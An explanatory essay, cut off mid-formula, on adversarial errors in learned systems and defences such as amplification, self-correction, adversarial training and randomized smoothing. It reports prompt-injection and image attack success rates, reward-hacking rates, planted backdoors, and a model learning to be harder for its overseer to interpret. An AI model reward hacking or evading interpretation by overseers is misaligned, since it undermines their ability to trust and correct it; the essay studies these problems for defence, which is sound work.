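# Adversarial errors in learned systems and how arguments between agents can help detect them

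## What is an adversarial error, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

An adversarial error is a mistake that a learned system makes on an input that a person or an optimisation process chose because the system fails on it. Such an input is called an adversarial input. These errors may be very rare in ordinary use but easy to produce for anyone who looks for them. Research on them grew rapidly in image recognition around 2013, and the same problem now affects chatbots, software agents and the automatic graders that developers use to train both. One proposal for catching these errors is debate, in which two AI agents argue against each other and a judge picks the winner.

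A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that names the object in a photograph, engineers collect photographs labelled with the correct names, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers hold back some of the labelled photographs from this process and run the program on them afterwards. The share it gets wrong is the test error.

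Test error is an average. It estimates how often the system will fail if inputs keep arriving in the same proportions as in the test set. An adversary wants to know whether the system fails on any input within reach. If a program fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the failure about 99 times in 100 (0.999999 to the power of 10,000 is 0.990). But someone who can easily find the bad input can make the program fail on every attempt. Even a well-run test that estimates the average accurately therefore gives little information about the worst input.

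### The image case

The classic demonstration is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which studied learned programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. The researchers took pictures that a network classified correctly. For each picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r the label l, while keeping every pixel within the valid brightness range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine that adjusts the pixels step by step towards the wrong label. It found a change that worked for every picture they tried. A person can hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals, yet AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole column of the paper's examples "ostrich".

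Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits best show why a test set misses adversarial errors. One small network got 1.64% of its test digits wrong. Tailored changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors in that network, and under noise so heavy that people can hardly read the digits, about half of the answers were still right. Szegedy and colleagues described the bad inputs as low-probability "pockets" that a directed search finds quickly but random sampling around a picture almost never hits.

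In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took such results as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts behind the labels. They also pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so network depth cannot fully explain it.

### How robust are current systems?

Image classifiers have become better at resisting adversarial inputs since then, but the hardened ones make more mistakes on untouched pictures. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial inputs during training and add them, correctly labelled, to the examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 hardened classifiers from a public leaderboard. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the most robust of them gets 78.80% of untouched pictures right. That falls to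 62.12% when a standard set of attacks may shift each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The best ordinary classifier gets 91% of untouched pictures right. Part of that difference comes from better designs, but hardened ImageNet models still score 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, a much easier collection with ten categories, the most robust model scores 93.6% on untouched pictures and 75.28% under attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be more robust models that nobody has submitted.

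These scores also cover only small changes to natural pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched an image generator's output for pictures that two hardened classifiers would confidently put into different categories. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. On pictures where a classifier disagreed with another, its answer matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched that participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

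The design forces part of that gap. Whatever a participant chooses, one of the two classifiers agrees and the other does not, so the four scores had to average about 50%. None of the four stood out, which is more informative. A cleaner comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

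Chatbots that accept pictures have the same weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports attacks that got GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe a slightly altered picture as something else. They succeeded up to 97% of the time, and up to 93% when the target model was never queried while the picture was being prepared. These are best cases, by the paper's own measure of success. Vulnerability varies widely between models. Among the small open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, with larger changes to the picture in the Granite case.

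Much of the testing with text concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

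Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the competitors could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers usually cannot do. But a rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts at the 0.5% rate were independent, 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

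Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has published more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in December 2026. Attackers given up to 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI laboratories, but says it pays for the public ones itself (Gray Swan, 2026).

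So attacks now take more effort, at least against the best-defended models, but the failures are still there. In 2025, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute also found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for some kinds of harmful request. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Like any other test set, a fixed list of old attacks can miss new weaknesses, and OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to keep finding them.

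### Random, systematic and adversarial errors

A familiar way to deal with an unreliable judge is to ask several and go with the majority. Whether this helps depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose that five judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them err, and the probability of that is

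10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. Mistakes of this sort are random errors. They vary from one attempt to the next, so repetition and voting reduce them.

Now suppose the five judges are copies of one program, with a flaw that makes it wrong on the same tenth of all questions every time. Each copy still errs 10% of the time, and a test that puts every question to one judge once gives the same score as before. But because this error is systematic, the majority is now wrong 10% of the time too, and 500 copies would do no better. If an adversary can choose the question and picks one from that tenth, the majority is wrong every time.

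Real systems tend to fall somewhere between full independence and identical copies. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, then showed them to a smaller network they had trained separately, which got 20.3% of them wrong. When they showed the larger network digits altered to fool the smaller one, it got 6.6% wrong. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. They also found that networks trained on entirely separate sets of pictures shared some failures. A panel of different models is thus better than a panel of copies, but the 0.86% assumes that the models fail independently, which they probably don't, and an adversary will look for inputs on which they fail together.

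Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same distinction in an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai. Repetition can raise the chance of success on any fixed input, provided that the chance is high enough to begin with. There are other inputs on which a system may always fail, and for those Christiano wanted a method that makes the bad inputs harder to find, which he called security amplification. (An adversary can exploit random errors as well, by trying again, as the 200 attempts above illustrate.)

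### Training as the adversary

A search of this kind can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since people are too slow to score millions of answers, the evaluator is often a learned system itself. Its score can be treated as the true quality of the answer plus the evaluator's error. Training raises this sum without distinguishing its two parts, so it favours an answer whose high score comes from error as much as one whose high score comes from quality.

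Suppose the evaluator wrongly approves one bad answer in 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 bad answers has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But a training run that produces a million bad answers will include about a hundred that the evaluator wrongly approves, and each approval leads the algorithm to make similar answers slightly more common. By the end of training, the model may usually produce a kind of answer that was very rare at first. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise the evaluator's score, including any part of the score that is error, much as Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser adjusted the pixels of images to raise a classifier's error.

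The result, which researchers call reward hacking, is a system that scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Gray Swan measures it as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates iAfrica reports range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from tests of finished models, so they do not show which evaluator mistakes during training, if any, led to the cheating. They do suggest that the problem is common in current systems and that its size depends heavily on how the developer built the model.

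### Where the error can lie

Suppose a chatbot summarises a medical trial, gets the dose wrong, and still receives a high score. Perhaps the learned evaluator missed the error because fluent summaries with plenty of figures tended to be good ones in its training examples, so it scored the summary on those features. Or perhaps it accurately reproduced the judgements of the people whose ratings it was trained on, and those people never opened the trial's tables.

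More human ratings can help an evaluator that learned the raters' standards badly. But if the raters are at fault, more ratings of the same kind will only reinforce the mistake, because a good imitation of a person also fails on the inputs that fool the person. Christiano made a related distinction in the exchange with Wei Dai. He hoped that amplification could, in the best case, remove the vulnerabilities that come from the human overseer, but said it would never fix those that the learning process introduces.

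The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right, or which of two arguing agents has won. A human judge may miss the wrong dose just as the raters did, and a model judge may add its own errors from training.

Self-play is training in which a model improves by playing a game against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. An equilibrium is a state of a game in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when each chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. A proof about how agents behave at equilibrium applies to a trained model only to the extent that training has brought the model close to equilibrium.

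## How can a flawed system be turned into a more secure one?

When a program gets a question wrong, the right answer can sometimes be worked out from its answers to other questions. This can help even when every copy of the program would give the same wrong answer to the original question. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) used this idea to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certainly right on any input, including one that an adversary picks, without having to find out where the original program goes wrong.

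Their proof covers only certain mathematical functions. Paul Christiano later looked for a similar method that would work for judgements in general, and he had plausible arguments for it rather than a proof.

### Programs that correct themselves

The method is easiest to see with a linear function, which is one where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is f(x) = 7x, with only the last two digits of the result kept, so that all the arithmetic is modulo 100. Suppose that a program P computes this correctly for most of the 100 possible inputs but gets 12 wrong, and an adversary who knows this asks for f(12). Instead of running P on 12, the user picks a random number r from 0 to 99 and calculates

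P(12 + r) − P(r).

If r is 50, the program has to multiply 62 and 50 by 7. It returns 34 and 50. Subtracting gives 34 − 50 = −16, which is 84 modulo 100, the correct value of 7 × 12.

The adversary chose 12 but cannot choose r. For any x, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, so the program runs on two random inputs instead of one chosen by the adversary. If it errs on 1/8 of all inputs, each run is wrong with probability 1/8. The two errors are not independent, because r determines both inputs, but the probability that at least one run is wrong is at most the sum, 1/4. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) give this argument in *Lecture 12*, with the input split into y and x − y.

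Repetition now works, because every trial uses a new r. A systematic error on the input 12 has become a random error. If each trial fails a quarter of the time, the probability that at least 6 out of 11 fail is

Σ C(11, k) × (1/4)ᵏ × (3/4)¹¹⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 11, which is 143,980 / 4,194,304,

or about 3.4%. With 101 trials it is about 1 in 30 million. The proof does assume that the program's answer depends only on its input. A program that could remember earlier questions, or see r in advance, could cheat.

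The user also needs to know that the program is right on 7/8 of its inputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, shows how to test this without an answer key. The tester picks random numbers x₁ and x₂ and checks whether P(x₁) + P(x₂) equals P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always returns 0 would pass, so a second test compares the outputs for neighbouring inputs. In the example, the output must go up by 7 whenever the input goes up by 1.

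Even the check on sums needs a strict pass mark. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong describe a function that passes it 7 times in 9 but agrees with the closest linear function on only a third of inputs. A theorem guarantees that if the check fails less than 2/9 of the time, some linear function agrees with the program on all but that share of inputs.

### Why this rarely works for human judgements

The method relies on random self-reducibility. A function has this property if f(x) can be easily calculated from the values of f at a few other inputs, each of which is random on its own. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) notes that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that every such function has a self-corrector. If the calculation uses c random inputs, the program can err on up to 1/(4c) of all inputs and each trial will still succeed with probability at least 3/4.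 To multiply two numbers modulo a third, the corrector randomly splits each number into two parts and calls the program four times, so the program can err on at most 1/16 of all inputs. The method also works for matrix multiplication and, with Richard Lipton's corrector, for any function that can be written as a low-degree polynomial.

Most judgements are unlikely to be self-correctable. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, a self-correctable problem that is hard in the worst case must also be hard on average. Otherwise, one could solve the hard cases by turning them into random ones. But many real judgements seem to be easy most of the time and very hard occasionally. For example, most summaries of medical trials are quick to check, but a few contain an error that would take an expert days to find.

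Complexity theory also offers evidence that random self-reducibility is far from universal. *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, by Feigenbaum and Fortnow, shows that NP-complete problems are not random-self-reducible with questions chosen in advance, unless a hierarchy of problem classes collapses in a way that most theorists consider unlikely. NP-complete problems, which include many timetabling puzzles, have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. The paper also shows that the complete problems of some other classes do have the property, so difficulty alone does not rule it out.

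Correcting a judge of medical summaries in this way would require mixing the summary with random material so that each mixture looked like an ordinary random case, then calculating the verdict on the original from the verdicts on the mixtures. There is no known way to do this. The method works for numbers because they can be added, but verdicts on summaries have no comparable operation.

Some learned models do have enough structure. A company that trains a model for a client could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the company knows how to trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority whose screening model approves a fraudulent return if the filer writes the address in a secretly chosen way. Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors are undetectable unless the defender can break standard encryption.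 The paper's method removes backdoors without detecting them, by running the model on random inputs and combining the outputs. This works if the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. A related method covers some other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees.

Randomized smoothing, an older defence, runs the model on many inputs close to the suspicious one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who builds the model can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably changing average accuracy. In their own method, each query looks like a random draw from the ordinary data, so the attacker could corrupt most of the answers only by making the model visibly bad. The result is still only as good as an honestly trained model would have given, so it can include mistakes that such a model would have made.

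### Making random failures rarer

In 2016 Christiano took up the problem for tasks without algebraic structure to exploit. He framed it in terms of policies, the rules a person or system follows to turn inputs into answers or actions. His larger plan was to have many copies of a weak but trustworthy policy work together on problems too hard for one copy, but this can multiply errors. If a job takes ten copies, each goes wrong 1% of the time, and one bad copy can spoil the result, the job fails almost 10% of the time. Reliability amplification means combining copies of a policy so that its random failures become rarer.

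In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each copy independently turns malicious 1% of the time. The scheme fails when two or more are malicious, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is malicious about 2.9% of the time. If the two good copies cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, the system picks the malicious proposal in a third of those cases, and its overall failure rate is still 1%. If they can always recognise a good proposal, the rate falls to 0.03% or less.

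Voting is harder here than in arithmetic because a question may have many good answers. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and a policy that picks one at random. If copies with different good answers have no way to agree, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. He also assumed that the copies are about equally able, because a malicious copy much cleverer than the others could propose something with a flaw they would miss.

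Taking a majority vote among three copies of a policy makes failure more likely on an input where the policy usually fails. If each copy fails independently 60% of the time, the majority fails 64.8% of the time.

### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano proposed security amplification, which uses many calls to a policy to build a more secure one. It is meant for bad inputs, on which the original policy fails almost every time. He preferred to measure security by how hard bad inputs are to find rather than by how common they are, since a rare input can still be easy to construct. If bad inputs are hard enough to find, nobody will come across one in practice.

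He wanted each round of the process to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. If an attacker needs an hour to find one at first, and each round doubles the time, then after 20 rounds it will take about 120 years. If each round only added an hour, it would take 21 hours.

Each round also makes the system slower. In Christiano's description, the original policy answers in about a second and the amplified one may take a day. If one round needs 1,000 calls, three stacked rounds need a billion calls. So after each round, developers would train a fast model to imitate the slow system, a step called distillation, and start the next round from that model. They could start the process with a person. The first model would inherit the person's weaknesses, amplification would reduce them, the next model would inherit what was left, and so on.

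Security amplification, like self-correction in programs, needs a fairly good starting point. The proof for linear functions does not apply to a program that is wrong on half of its inputs, and Christiano expected security amplification to fail if random inputs often made the initial policy misbehave. He thought people were secure enough to begin with, because other people cannot reliably exploit a careful person.

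### Meta-execution and three weaknesses

Christiano specifically proposed meta-execution, in which many copies of a policy process an input together, and no copy sees the whole input or follows the whole chain of reasoning. For example, a copy that has to interpret a sentence may receive only a message that there is a sentence with a certain list of words. Each word in the list is a reference to another copy, which has seen that word and can answer questions about it. The first copy asks what it needs to know and produces a result that other copies can refer to in the same way.

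So the input a copy receives depends partly on the attacker and partly on what the other copies have done with the attacker's input. The other copies try not to produce anything that might cause a failure, and Christiano hoped this would make it harder for an attacker to get past them. He considered how this would work for some imagined weaknesses.

Suppose that a policy fails whenever its input contains the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows this, so nobody can filter the phrase out. But with meta-execution, one copy of the policy sees the word "playing", another sees "solitaire", and another handles the claim that somebody is not doing something. The copies can also make some choices at random, so that an attacker cannot easily steer them into forming the phrase themselves. The attacker would have to engineer a situation in which they are likely to form it despite the randomness,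 which is probably much harder than typing the phrase. If the phrase still occasionally turns up by chance, reliability amplification can deal with those failures. These techniques would not help a policy that failed on a phrase as common as "one more", because it would not have been secure enough to start with.

Some arguments might convince people whether or not their conclusions are true. Splitting such an argument into individual words does not help, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. Christiano suggested that copies could evaluate it abstractly. One copy asks whether a conclusion follows from two premises without looking at what these statements claim, and other copies look at them and reply. The first copy then judges whether a series of such replies justifies accepting the argument's conclusion. If one reply was wrong, further rounds can break that step into smaller ones.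 But the first copy may also have misjudged the series, and a later review may misjudge that copy's reasoning in the same way.

In the worst case, an argument convinces people and still convinces them when they examine how they evaluated it, when they examine that examination, and so on at every level. Christiano called this a fixed point, a mathematical term for something that a process leaves unchanged. It would block progress because, after any number of rounds, attacking the system would be no harder than finding that argument.

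Christiano had trouble thinking of a plausible example, and wondered whether an argument that survived so much scrutiny would deserve to be called a trick. But people can endorse a false argument at more than one level. Suppose that one person in 100 has a disease, and that a test for it is right 90% of the time for ill and healthy people alike. Among 1,000 people, 9 ill and 99 healthy ones will test positive, so somebody who tests positive is only about 8% likely to be ill. It is easy to conclude that the figure is 90%. If the copies all share this misconception, they may still find the error if one of them thinks of counting. If none does, and there is no opponent with a reason to point it out, they may approve the argument at every level.

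People sometimes react immediately to a question and cannot say why, so their reaction cannot be broken into pieces. Such an intuition can be wrong, as when a person panics at a thought experiment about torture and gives an irrational answer. Christiano suggested asking the question again with many details changed at random, looking for reasons such reactions might be unreliable, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others.

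Changing a question's details is closer to randomized smoothing than to adding r to x, because the altered questions are still centred on the original, whereas x + r is a completely random input. Like randomized smoothing, the method fails if the whole neighbourhood of the original question triggers the bad response, because all the variants will trigger it too.

Christiano described these arguments as vague. He thought people could test them by playing the part of the copies, and a programming project he worked on that summer made him more optimistic. He did not report any measurement of how much harder an attack became.

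### Attacks on the whole group

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. A commenter called eric_langlois won $3,000 of it for an objection to meta-execution, posted under *Prize for probable problems*. Langlois argued that an attacker may be able to take over the group of copies even if no single copy ever misbehaves. Meta-execution is Turing complete, so copies following suitable rules could run any computer program. An input might describe a program that the copies carry out in small, harmless-looking steps until the group produces whatever answer the attacker wanted.

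Not every group would be vulnerable to this attack, but Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be. He compared it to return-oriented programming, in which a hacker controls the order in which fragments of a computer's existing code run, without adding any new code. William Saunders added that copies are less able to notice such an attack when they see less of the input. Measures that protect each copy may therefore leave the whole group more exposed.

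A group can also go wrong without an attacker. Christiano described a group that asks what the user wants, gets a representation of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Although both questions seem innocent, the group may now be pursuing its own picture of the user's values instead of cooperating with the user. He thought that avoiding this would require a better theory of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

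In the discussion of the prize, Christiano said a participant's earlier comment had made him lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He later added a note to the original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear to him that meta-execution could not work on its own.

### Breaking questions down, and what gets lost

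Christiano also wrote a follow-up that tried to explain more exactly why breaking questions down should make a group secure. He imagined drawing questions at random, using a mixture of reasonable methods, and defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability of drawing Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up about once in a million draws has a complexity of 20.

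Suppose the simplest question that makes an individual misbehave has a complexity of 40, and a group of these individuals can break any question above 30 into simpler ones. The group can then keep dividing a question of complexity 40 or more until every piece is below 40, where individuals answer safely. So an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one member, and a group made up of such groups should be even harder to attack.

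This relies on the pieces being simpler than the original, which Christiano argued for as follows. One way to draw a question is to draw a bigger question first and then pick one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. Let half of all draws work this way, and let each big question have N sub-questions. Then for a sub-question Q′,

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers every big question Qᵢ that gives rise to Q′. The sub-question "When did this event happen?" might come from a question about whether the event caused the Great Depression, or from one about whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. If no single big question makes up more than 1/(2N) of the sum, Q′ is more probable than any of them and therefore simpler. With N = 16, somebody who sees only the sub-question must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing where it came from. Each split has to throw away about 5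 bits of information.

Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected a better one to turn up. The argument also requires that the simplest questions are safe, which people could test. He estimated that ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would write about 2 million a year, and that a little deliberate searching might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as fast as random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would include no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

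Those guesses were about people, and there is less reason for confidence if the starting policy is a language model, since attackers beat every model in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition.

Some skills are lost when a task is broken into smaller parts. A person who learned French from many examples may translate well without being able to explain how, and a group in which nobody sees a whole sentence will translate worse. Christiano proposed breaking such tasks down anyway and accepting the loss. After enough rounds, the system might know no French at all and only be able to recommend a dictionary. In effect, the process would replace the original person with one who can answer only the billion most common questions.

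The plan then depends on whether enough copies of this impoverished person, working together, could still reason in arbitrarily sophisticated ways. Christiano called a policy universal if copies of it could do this. A universal policy would not need to know French, provided that the copies could work out how to learn it from people and books. If the impoverished person is universal, a giant table of recorded answers to simple questions would in principle be enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Christiano left open whether the impoverished person is universal.

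### How strong an adversary?

Wei Dai doubted that AI systems should have to meet such a demanding standard, and hoped that people could control AI without making it robust to adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that this depends on the adversary. He would be content with robustness against adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. An attacker with enough power can always break into the building where a computer stands, and he found it easy to believe that a much smarter adversary would always have some equivalent attack.

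Dai did not see how this limit made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. Engineers can prove that it is secure, but here the proof would need an exact definition of "no smarter than the best AI". They can also find and fix its weaknesses before an adversary finds them, but an adversary even slightly smarter than the engineers may find some they missed.

Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, perhaps with the help of red teams, which attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Dai answered that some other AI might have abilities the red team lacked. A person would also have to teach the red team which outcomes count as catastrophic, so it would overlook any catastrophe the person could not recognise.

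Dai's objections are strong against any method that has to find each weakness before fixing it. Security amplification appealed to Christiano because it might protect a system from weaknesses that nobody had found, just as breaking up the input protects it from the magic phrase. He told Dai that he had nothing close to a solution, only an approach that people could try to make work or show couldn't work. But Dai's original hope is also hard to maintain when developers train a system against a learned evaluator, because the training then acts as an adversary.

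Christiano acknowledges that even in the best case, the weaknesses that come from the learning process would remain. Each distillation trains a new model, which may fail on inputs that the system it imitates handles well. Some models may be unable to represent a secure policy. Distillation also needs an overseer who can tell what the new model is doing, and amplification does not protect that overseer from the model in training.

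Christiano therefore hoped, at most, for a policy as secure as the learning algorithm itself. The pictures that Szegedy and colleagues altered show how serious that limit can be. People could still recognise what was in them, so a more secure human judge would not have prevented the networks' mistakes. Developers have to look for such errors in the trained model.

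## How are hidden failures searched for, and why is one critic not enough?

The most direct way to look for errors in a trained model is to attack it with inputs meant to make it fail. In adversarial training, developers attack the model, retrain it on the failures they find, and attack it again. A program can repeat this process alone for images, because a photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels still shows a dog. In text, changing one word can change the right answer, so a person usually has to check whether each apparent failure is real.

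### Paying people to find failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they had a language model read three sentences of a story and write the next one. A second model, the classifier, scored each new sentence for whether a character was injured in it, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The researchers treated an injury that got past the classifier as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

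The researchers started with about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction, and then attacked the classifier in three ways. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand, watching the classifier's score as they edited. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the passages that had worked. Finally, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements that would lower the score. To make sure any gain came from the attacks and not from extra data, the researchers removed an ordinary passage for every adversarial one they added.

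Christiano had proposed the project, and one of its main measures, how long an attacker needs to find a new failure, matches his idea of security. With the editing tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The failures also became somewhat milder. One passage that fooled the original classifier reveals through dialogue that a character has lost a hand. The worst in a sample of ten that fooled the final classifier only implies that somebody's father has died.

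So three rounds of attacks doubled the difficulty once, and a contractor could still beat the filter in under half an hour.

The final classifier did not do measurably better than the original on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and each classifier missed two of these. Both missed so few largely because the researchers had set the threshold very low, at about 0.2%. The classifiers therefore also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but the language model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. The researchers did not know whether such a strict threshold would reduce quality so little on other tasks.

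Two misses in 100,000 passages is about 20 in a million, and confirming a much lower rate by random testing is slow. Suppose a filter passes 100,000 tests with no misses. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one miss in the next m uses is m / (m + 100,001), which is 91% for a million uses.

The attack times also depend on who is attacking. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, whereas the researchers, using the same tool but different tricks, came up with more direct injuries. In the interview *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The classifier had improved against the kinds of attack it was trained on, but he thought it had probably made little progress against some others. His team had also tried and failed to train a language model to do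 the attacking, which OpenAI later managed with GPT-Red.

### Describing an input that nobody can write

Some failures are impossible to trigger for an attacker who has to write out the whole input. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A model might behave well unless its input contains those factors. No attacker could produce that input during training, but it could turn up in ordinary use years later, after somebody has factored the number.

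In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe the bad input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". There is then nothing to run the model on, so an overseer has to examine the model and estimate how it would behave. Training pushes down a penalty, which in one version is

P(D) × P(bad | D),

where P(D) is the probability that an input met in use fits the description, and P(bad | D) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Suppose the overseer thinks that one input in 10,000 will contain the factors and that the model would then misbehave 95% of the time. The penalty is 0.000095. A description that fits one input in 1,000, with a 1% chance of misbehaviour, scores only 0.00001, so the attacker should choose the description with the factors.

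Without P(D), the attacker could defeat any model by describing "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". Christiano wanted to rule out such descriptions, and multiplying by P(D) has much the same effect if such inputs are unlikely enough. The method's goal is also narrower than correctness. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful are acceptable, so a model always has some acceptable way to respond.

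The hard part is estimating P(bad | D). Christiano proposes using an amplified version of the model to estimate it, on the assumption that this version has all the original's knowledge. But the amplified version would probably also need tools for reading the original's internal computations, and whether the method works may depend on progress on such tools.

Training against the overseer's estimate also makes the overseer another evaluator whose errors the model can exploit. The penalty falls if the model becomes safer, but it also falls if the model becomes harder for the overseer to interpret. It may be enough for the overseer to catch bad tendencies before the model has learned to hide them, but it would be difficult to confirm that it had caught them in time.

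### Proving that nearby inputs are safe

When attackers fail to find an error, they may not have searched well enough. Certification replaces the search with a proof that no input within a certain distance of the original changes the model's answer. For large image classifiers, the usual method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer.

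Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection the vote gives. Let σ be the strength of the noise. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Then no change to the picture shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

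can change the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, at least 90% of noisy copies come out as "dog", and no other label gets more than 10%. Then

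R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

An attacker who stays within this radius could change a single brightness value by 163 steps out of 255, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, and the vote would still be "dog". But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 brightness values in a typical colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by less than half a step.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most votes after a move of length d, given that 90% of the copies came out as "dog" before it. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. It still labels a noisy copy "dog" with probability

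Φ(1.28 − d/σ),

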